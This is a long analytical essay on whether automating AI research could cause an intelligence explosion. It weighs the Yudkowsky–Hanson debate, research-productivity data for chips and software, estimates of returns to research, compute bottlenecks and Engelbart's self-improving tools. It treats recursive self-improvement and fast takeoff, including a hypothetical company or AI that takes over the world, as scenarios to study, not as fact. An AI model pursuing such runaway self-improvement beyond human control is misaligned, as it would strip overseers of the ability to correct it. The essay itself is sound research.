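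Large language models are a later and better test of how much a single method can do. They use one fairly simple design for a huge range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture better than Hanson's. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, they depend on accumulated human knowledge, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

The pace surprised Yudkowsky himself. He said in 2017 that he had lost money betting that AlphaGo would improve more slowly than it did. In a September 2021 comment, he wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" in the 2010s than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the part of his forecast he felt sure of.

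It also suggests that he was wrong about what would drive progress. He had emphasised self-improvement in 2008, but these gains came from people training larger networks on more data. The faster progress therefore supports his general view of AI less than it would if his model had predicted it. A model that underestimated progress without self-improvement may also be wrong about how much self-improvement will add.

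He may also have overestimated how surprised other people were. In another discussion he recalled that good forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol. A reader found that forecasts on two sites had put the chance at about 65 percent just before the match. By then DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, so forecasters had some warning.

### Smooth but fast

Yudkowsky's broader objection to using smooth trends as reassurance is that someone can usually find a measure, after the fact, on which progress looks gradual, but it may not be the one people cared about at the time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of progress hasn't changed.

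The study includes a case of very fast progress along a trend. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, mostly through better lasers. At that rate, it doubled every 13 months. The researchers found one jump, at the start of the fast growth, but judged the earlier trend too unclear to call the jump robust. The list of ten events therefore leaves out this case, though it is one of the most extreme accelerations in the collection.

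Many of the older records are too sparse for this kind of analysis. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, but perhaps only because nobody has found records of the machines in between. Only 20 of the 88 jumps in the study were robust. Grace expected further checking to correct many details, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three of the ten main events.

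Even with perfect data, the study would not be a good test of an intelligence explosion. If an AI's capability had been doubling every year and then rose a thousandfold in the next, that would be ten doublings, or ten years of progress in one. The study would count this as a nine-year jump, too small to be even a moderate discontinuity. Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on their own computers would not count as a discontinuity either. The doubling time in that example starts at 18 months and keeps halving, so each doubling would come at most nine months earlier than the pace of the previous one would predict.

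The ten events also happened without the feedback loop that Good described. A pyramid or a bridge, for example, can't design its successor or help engineers think. Large jumps can therefore come from ordinary human work, especially when a new principle becomes usable or someone spends heavily on a goal that others have ignored. To learn whether progress speeds up further progress, we would need to know how much research went into each improvement and how much that improvement helped the researchers with later work. AI Impacts recorded only a guess at the effort involved, on a scale of one to five.

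## Research effort and the progress of computer chips

For computer chips, there are records of the research effort that AI Impacts could only guess at. Chip companies report their research spending every year, and they publish the number of transistors on each new processor. Economists can therefore measure progress per unit of research as well as progress per year. Chips have improved at a steady rate each year, but the research needed to maintain that rate has grown enormously. People who expect AI progress to accelerate and people who doubt it both cite these figures.

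### Eighteen times the research

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines it as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates. If a company spends $100 million in a year when such graduates earn $50,000 on average, it has 2,000 effective researchers, whether it spent the money on salaries or equipment. Less talented researchers count for less, provided they earn less.

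The economists collected spending data for 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published in the *American Economic Review* gives the same result.

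| Field | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Wheat, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | × 2 | ÷ 3.8 |
| Cotton, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials, 1975–2006 | × 16 | ÷ 23 |
| US economy since the 1930s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |

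Cotton is the only exception in the table. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, so ideas can get easier to find for a while in some fields. Its productivity then fell. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. The figure for the whole economy suggests that new industries did not make up for exhausted ones.

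The measured rise in chip research depends on which companies are included. The narrowest count of the industry's research gives an eightfold rise, while Intel and its competitor AMD alone give a 352-fold rise. Nintil, a blog, suggests that Intel may have become worse at research, which is different from ideas becoming harder to find. But Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its spending would have multiplied as it grew even if its researchers had remained just as good. The 18-fold figure avoids this problem because it covers the whole industry.

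### What counts as harder

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reasonably asks why constant percentage growth should be the standard. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, a three-million-fold increase. A researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to the percentage growth rate as one in 1971, but added about 165,000 times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

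Newer studies of American companies dispute the general finding. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows companies over 45 years and finds that they now get more patents for each unit of research. It also finds strong evidence of falling output unrelated to patenting. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that research raised manufacturers' productivity more and more between 1976 and 2018, but that new ideas also became obsolete faster.

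These studies measure something different from technical progress. Companies can file more patents for smaller ideas, and a product that takes customers from a rival may be only slightly better. *The Rising Returns to R&D* also accepts that narrow technical fields can run out of easy ideas. Its example, quoted in himaginary's (2025) Japanese blog post *研究開発の収益の上昇*, is the slowing growth in the number of transistors on processor chips. The paper's evidence therefore doesn't overturn the result for chips.

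### How the same figures give an r of 5

Falling research productivity doesn't settle whether a feedback loop would accelerate. As *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues, growth depends on the balance between how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly people get better at finding them. The returns parameter r measures that balance.

The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so r is 35/7, or 5. Each doubling of research effort went with five doublings of transistors. Bloom and colleagues instead divide research growth by transistor growth and get β = 0.2, the mildest diminishing returns of any field they studied. They suggest that research productivity in chips still fell quickly because demand for better chips made research effort grow so quickly.

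The choice of companies hardly affects whether chips fall above or below the threshold. Counting only Intel's research gives an r of about 2.6, and the narrowest count of the industry gives about 7. A more serious uncertainty is how much research had accumulated by 1971, because r is based on cumulative research and the economists measured annual spending. If the total by then equalled only five years of spending at the 1971 level, cumulative research doubled 5.7 times by 2014, and r is about 3.8.

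Discoveries from other fields may also have inflated r. If materials scientists outside the industry helped to improve chips, the calculation counts their work as the output of chip researchers, which makes chip research look more productive than it was. This can't explain why measured productivity fell, unless the outside help was declining.

Better computers inflate r in a similar way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips already power better chip-design tools. At a given wage, the measure of research effort counts a million dollars' worth of computers as the same number of researchers, even if newer machines are far faster. If computing made up a fifth of the research input and improved by 35 percent a year, the true input grew by about 14 percent a year instead of 7, and r falls to 2.5. Computing would have to make up about four-fifths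 of the input to bring r down to 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from an r of about 5, in their case for computation per dollar. They assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the research input, which reduces r to 3. They double it to 6 because developers with more computation can also train more capable AIs, then lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. After another reduction for physical limits, they still think r is comfortably above 1. They give a chance of about 65 percent that AI-designed chips would lead to accelerating progress without help from better software or more factories, if regulation and other human obstacles didn't interfere. They call the paper a rough research note, and most of its adjustments are judgement calls. But even without the doubling,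 r would be about 2 before the reduction for physical limits.

The chip results don't make 5 a reasonable guess for AI research in general, because the same method gives about 0.3 for the American economy and 0.14 for corn seed. Chips are good evidence about a loop in which AI improves chips, but using them as a guide to other research means relying on the most favorable case in the study.

### Computers as the researchers

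Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. In his series, the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, so the series ends after 36 months. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. With β = 0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent more thinking than the last, so the times become 18, 10.3, 5.9 and so on, and the series ends after 42 months. The diminishing returns that required 18 times as many researchers would therefore delay his end date by only six months.

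By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, because he expected better algorithms and wider use of existing computers to matter more. He still expected very fast thinking to arrive eventually, since processors already carry out steps far faster than neurons.

The example also assumes that better chips make each researcher think faster. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same paper that the speed at which a processor can carry out steps one after another has barely increased since about 2004. Newer chips mostly do more things at once, so running the researchers on them would give more researchers rather than faster ones, and a larger team can't always finish sooner.

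### Factories and experiments

Some research steps take just as long however fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky gives the example of astronomers, who would still have to wait for limited telescope time if they thought twice as fast. Theoretical mathematicians seldom have to wait for anything except their own thinking. He suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, the researchers limit its progress more than the equipment does. Most laboratories do close, so he concludes that faster thinking would speed up most fields.

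Chip design and chip production get different results on this test, because designers go home at night while factories usually run around the clock. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a factory can begin making a new design within weeks, but matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year. New factories take several years to build. If each generation of chips needs a year to spread, the series of 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months becomes 18, 12 and 12. Chips would then double every year, only twice as fast as they did from 1971 to 2014.

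Larger improvements in each generation could make up for the wait. But engineers learn part of what they need for the next generation by making the current one, so larger steps would have to rely more on simulation. In the general model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the development cycle also becomes the limit on progress once research is fast enough.

Yudkowsky recognised this problem and compared slow equipment to the delayed neutrons in the Chicago pile. He replied that an AI would put its effort into whatever was holding it back. For example, if it could work out protein structures by thought alone, it might soon design molecular machines and no longer need large factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, but this has not led to molecular factories. That is only weak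 evidence against him, since he was imagining a far more capable AI, but it does show that a field can solve its main intellectual problem and still need years of physical work.

Physical limits also leave less room for progress than the equations suggest. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better chip technology could increase the computation available to AI about a millionfold before reaching those limits. That is about 20 doublings, slightly fewer than chips went through from 1971 to 2014.

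### Why more scientists have not meant faster science

Effort has also grown much faster than the pace of progress in fields other than chips. Yudkowsky thinks science as a whole gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he admits this is an impression of many fields he doesn't know well. He considers several explanations, which have very different consequences for AI.

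Problems may have become harder at about the same rate that fields added scientists. He finds this plausible for Intel, which plans its research years ahead and can hire the people it needs to stay on schedule. It seems less likely in academic science, where politics largely determines funding and nobody is trying to keep progress constant.

Discoveries may also have to come in a certain order. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Yudkowsky points out that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that it expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Doubling the staff would have been expensive, though, since Intel already spent about 17 percent of its sales on research. Carl Shulman also suggests that Intel might be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

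Yudkowsky favors the explanation that people work together badly. Scientists have to explain their ideas in words, and they spend years learning what their colleagues already know. He suspects that committees fund the wrong work, and that large organisations have room for only a few people who feel responsible for important results. His example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The crowd played much better than its best members could have alone, but much worse than its total brainpower might suggest. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

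We can't tell from the record for chips which explanation is right, because an r of 5 fixes only the ratio of λ to β. Extra researchers may have been fully useful while ideas got harder to find (λ = 1, β = 0.2), or they may have added very little while ideas barely got harder to find (λ = 0.1, β = 0.02). Either pair of values gives steady growth of 35 percent a year when research grows by 7 percent a year. The table shows what each explanation would imply if AIs took over the research, each doubling of chip performance doubled the number of AIs, and the first doubling took 18 months. It ignores factory delays and physical limits.

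| Explanation | λ for people | β | λ for AIs | Time until the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems get harder | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.5 years |
| Discoveries must come in order | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 28 years |
| People coordinate badly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 years |

The values of 0.1 are only examples, but they show how much the explanation matters. Harder problems would slow AI researchers as much as human ones, and the measured value of r already includes this effect. If discoveries have to come in order, adding AIs would help little, though making them think faster could still help wherever they didn't have to wait for experiments. Of the three explanations, only poor human coordination might not apply to AIs, because they could copy skills and partial results directly to one another.

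AIs could have coordination problems of their own. A thousand copies of one program may all try the same idea first, whereas a thousand people with different training probably wouldn't. Large numbers may also be a poor substitute for talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

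The speed of the increase also matters. Bloom and colleagues note that researchers would probably duplicate more of each other's work if a field doubled its research in one year than if it grew gradually. Chip research took about ten years to double, so a loop that doubled the number of AI researchers every few months would be far outside that experience. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar concern about the usual method of inferring an explosion from past growth rates.

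More recent models still leave the hardware side uncertain. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several kinds of research, so that progress in one helps the others. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves a model with separate software and hardware research to future work. To estimate λ for chips better, economists would need a period when research effort suddenly rose or fell, so they could see how quickly progress responded. The industry's effort rose too steadily from 1971 to 2014 to provide one.

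## How fast software has improved, and at what cost in research

A better program can run on existing chips as soon as it is finished, so a feedback loop in software would avoid the years that new chip factories take. For anyone who expects a fast takeoff, r for software therefore matters more than r for chips. It is harder to measure because, unlike with chips, nobody recorded the effort that mathematicians, students and hobbyists put into improving chess programs or sorting methods, and the early studies measured only the gains.

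### Chess programs, solvers and textbook algorithms

Yudkowsky compares two chess programs to show how far software can improve. By his figures, Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. About a decade later, Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent against them, so Rybka was much stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

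Both hardware figures are doubtful. The Deep Blue figure seems to leave out its 480 special-purpose chess chips, which did most of the searching. The Rybka figure looks like the clock speed of a desktop processor that could do several operations per clock cycle. Deep Blue's rating also comes from games against people, while Rybka's comes mostly from games against other programs. Chess software clearly improved a great deal in that decade, but the comparison is too rough to give a reliable multiple.

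Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for longer records. She covered chess and Go programs, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, some kinds of machine learning, and two general problem-solving methods, SAT solvers and mixed integer programming. SAT solvers look for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at once. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route. Grace measured progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware, and found gains roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. For example, if hardware made a task ten doublings faster, software would add another five to ten. Most of the gains came in small steps, and progress looked fairly smooth over several years.

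Her range is lower than a well-known claim from 2010 suggests. The US president's council of science advisers wrote, as quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Its example was a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. That is about 10 doublings from hardware and 15 from algorithms, which is much less lopsided. The example may also be unusual. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming, a close relative of the council's problem, attracted attention only after it had improved so much, and that other optimization problems improved less consistently.

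In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this selection problem by going through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They traced 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, and compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The gain from even a single invention depends on that size. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps and a better one takes about n·log₂n, so the better one is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million.

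About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to transform what people could do with them. For moderately large problems, between 30 and 43 percent had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Some families reached their limit early. John von Neumann described an efficient sorting method in 1945, and mathematicians have since proved that no method based on comparing items can do fundamentally better. Software in general is a poor reference class for AI, because progress ranges from none to enormous across families and nobody knows which of them AI design most resembles.

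### Training the same AI with less compute

In AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to train a program to a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with a doubling about every eight months.

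*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. A model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, much as the result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' ratings.

They then had to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Meta trained all the sizes of model in each Llama family with the same recipe, so differences between the sizes show the effect of compute alone. On average, multiplying the training compute by e, or about 2.7, added 0.168 points of capability. The best models also gained about 0.297 points a year beyond the gain from more compute. Without better algorithms, a gain of 0.297 points would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. So each year developers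 needed only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability.

This estimate is very uncertain because any error in the 0.168 carries into an exponent. The first Llama family gives a 5-fold gain a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to about 9-fold a year if we follow the models that used their compute most efficiently, whether or not they were the most capable.

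*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other recent estimates of about 3-fold a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. The stages after pretraining can matter a great deal. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the shift to models that reason at length before answering was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although these models also cost more to run.

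To find out which inventions produced the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions each made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped.

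The most important invention was the Transformer, a 2017 design that compares all the words in a passage with one another. It replaced the LSTM, which reads words one at a time. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as compute increased. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, it gives 352-fold for Transformers trained the way developers first trained them. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 figure by both factors gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The earlier figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large.

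This makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer but kept raising their budgets, its lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year, and someone measuring progress against the LSTM would have reported steadily improving algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. For a very small training run, they estimate the whole gain over the period at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

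*Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded instead that changes in how performance scales with compute contributed almost nothing. The experiments seem more trustworthy on this point, because an experimenter can change the algorithm while holding the compute budget fixed, or the reverse. Historically, compute budgets grew as algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate in a statistical fit. But the figures for 2023 are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

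If AIs had to improve software on a fixed stock of chips, they could not count on gains that appear only as compute budgets grow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at the existing size. Nobody can check this directly, because compute has never stopped growing for long.

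Progress at a fixed, modest level of performance is some evidence for the reply. The same paper reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain this gain.

### From efficiency to r

As with chips, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency tripled each year, a growth rate of ln 3. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that research effort also tripled each year. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the threshold for acceleration.

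The table shows r for other published estimates of efficiency and for different rates of growth in research effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effort doubles each year | Effort triples | Effort grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 6-fold | 2.58 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
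| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.93 |

Small mistakes in counting researchers can move r across 1. Suppose a company triples its staff each year, from 100 people to 900 in two years, and 40 of the first 100 do research. If 240 of the 900 do research, the research staff grew 2.45-fold a year, and an r of 1 calculated from total staff becomes 1.23. If 540 do research, it grew 3.7-fold a year and r becomes 0.84. Public headcounts rarely separate researchers from sales and office staff, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

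People are only part of the research input. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in training data. If he is right, the input should include spending on data, and omitting it makes r too high if that spending grew faster than the rest of the input. AI systems have also started to contribute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation that gives an r of 1 omits this contribution.

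*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for older kinds of software, using statistical models that allow for noise and sudden jumps. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
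| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The intervals are compatible with that, but most are also compatible with feedback failing to overcome diminishing returns.

The chess estimate comes from Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. Researchers can measure how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the volunteers added a neural network to judge positions. The technique came from programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess, so a count of Stockfish's contributors leaves out the people who invented it. Counting everyone who works on game-playing programs would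 include them, along with many people whose work never helped Stockfish. The choice of whom to count matters most in a young field, where a small group can grow much faster than the wider community around it, because faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r.

Erdil and colleagues also report the more basic problem that often no available record of research effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research surely has an effect, so the records must be poor measures of effort, and an r calculated from them deserves little confidence. Similarly, when Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, they wanted to include the falling price of light but could not assemble a record of all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

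An r slightly below 1 would still allow very fast progress for a while. Suppose AIs did all the research, r was 0.83 as in chess, and doubling the number of researchers made progress 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 7 percent longer than the last. The eleventh doubling would take about twice as long as the first, but by then the software would already be about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling took three months, the first ten would take about three and a half years. So over the next few years, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

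Ho and colleagues found that AI progress had sped up. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and by about 0.69 afterwards. But companies began to release reasoning models a few months later, and these seem a better explanation for the speedup than a feedback loop. The test for a change of speed was also unreliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated records that contained none.

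### Whether more researchers need more compute

The main objection to a software explosion is that past gains came while researchers had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development compute for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

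The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For example, if compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping.

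The table shows how much effective research increases when a company adds researchers but no compute, in a standard model that weights the two inputs equally.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how the threshold for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the threshold stays at r = 1, because effective research eventually grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. If σ is 1, the threshold is r = 2 when labour has half the weight and r = 3 when it has a third. Another Epoch AI estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models, which suggests a threshold near r = 3, and only one entry in the earlier table of r values is above 3.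 If σ is below 1, runaway growth requires ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce runaway growth without AI.

To estimate σ, they collected wages, headcounts, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover parts of 2014 to 2024 and give 27 observations, one per company per year. In their simpler model, any compute is useful for research, and σ is 2.58. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so the number of such experiments matters rather than total compute. In that model σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make the two inputs almost perfect complements.

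The estimates conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year and the largest models use four times as much compute each year, the cost of a full-sized experiment grows 2.8-fold each year, much faster than wages. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Given the falling price of compute, that suggests compute is replacing labour, but given the rising cost of large experiments, it suggests researchers can't do without them.

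Each estimate has a serious weakness. If the simpler model were right, adjusting for the size of a company's largest models should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the simpler model's estimate, to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it.

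The model with large experiments depends on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of full-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply about nine times as much compute for research as for final training, although the two sources may define research differently. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. In September 2026 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still cited only this attempt to estimate σ for AI research, and called its findings inconclusive.

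Researchers may be able to avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If they can reliably extrapolate from a training run a thousandth the size of the largest model, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. More skilled AI researchers might manage with even smaller runs. But some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage was only about 8-fold in their smallest comparison, and they estimate it was in the hundreds at 2023 compute budgets.

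A low σ would also allow a large temporary burst. In the table, research can at most double when σ is 0.5, but only because compute and labour have equal weight. If compute had a weight of 10 percent, the limit would be tenfold. AI progress at ten times its present rate would be alarming even if it never got any faster.

Work that only people can do sets a similar limit. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, unlimited compute can raise research capacity by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100-fold. If σ is close to zero, so that every task is indispensable, the limit falls to about tenfold. With σ at 0.5, raising AI's share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit to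 10,000-fold, so the last few tasks that AI can't do have a disproportionate effect.

AI companies could measure the effect of compute more directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would probably not settle the matter, because few managers could judge their team's progress precisely enough. As the table shows, doubling the researchers multiplies research by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. The gap is wider with ten times the researchers, at 1.8 and 4.3. A company is unlikely to hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams ten times as much AI labour and keep their compute for experiments the same.

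## Tools that help build better tools

Estimates of r are indirect evidence about what a feedback loop in research would do, but a few people have built such loops on purpose. They made a tool, used it to improve their own work, and then made a better tool. The best-known of these loops worked at first and then died out. Some of the reasons it died out would also apply to AI research, but others would apply much less.

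### Engelbart and the UberTool

In November 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff planned to develop a set of tools that improved one another, then repeat the process with the improved tools in a rapid burst until the company could more or less take over the world. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that this plan was reasonable. The next day he described someone who had come close to trying it.

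Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His group invented the mouse and built a working system of linked documents, which the group used to write its own software and reports. In a famous demonstration in 1968, he showed these tools and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals.

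Hanson considered Engelbart's work close to a perfect test of the UberTool idea. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another unusually quickly, and he led a skilled team for years. He never claimed that his group could take over the world, and it didn't pull ahead of other computer researchers. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given it beforehand.

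Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, a post in the debate collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He argued that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at inventing further things like the mouse. Engelbart's tools helped his team write, edit and find documents, but they helped much less with deciding what to build and working out how to build it.

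If tools speed up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For example, if 80 percent of the work goes ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast.

| Speed-up of the part the tools help with | Overall speed-up if that part is 20% of the work | Overall speed-up if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.11 | 1.67 |
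| 4 times | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 1.22 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 1.25 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 5 |

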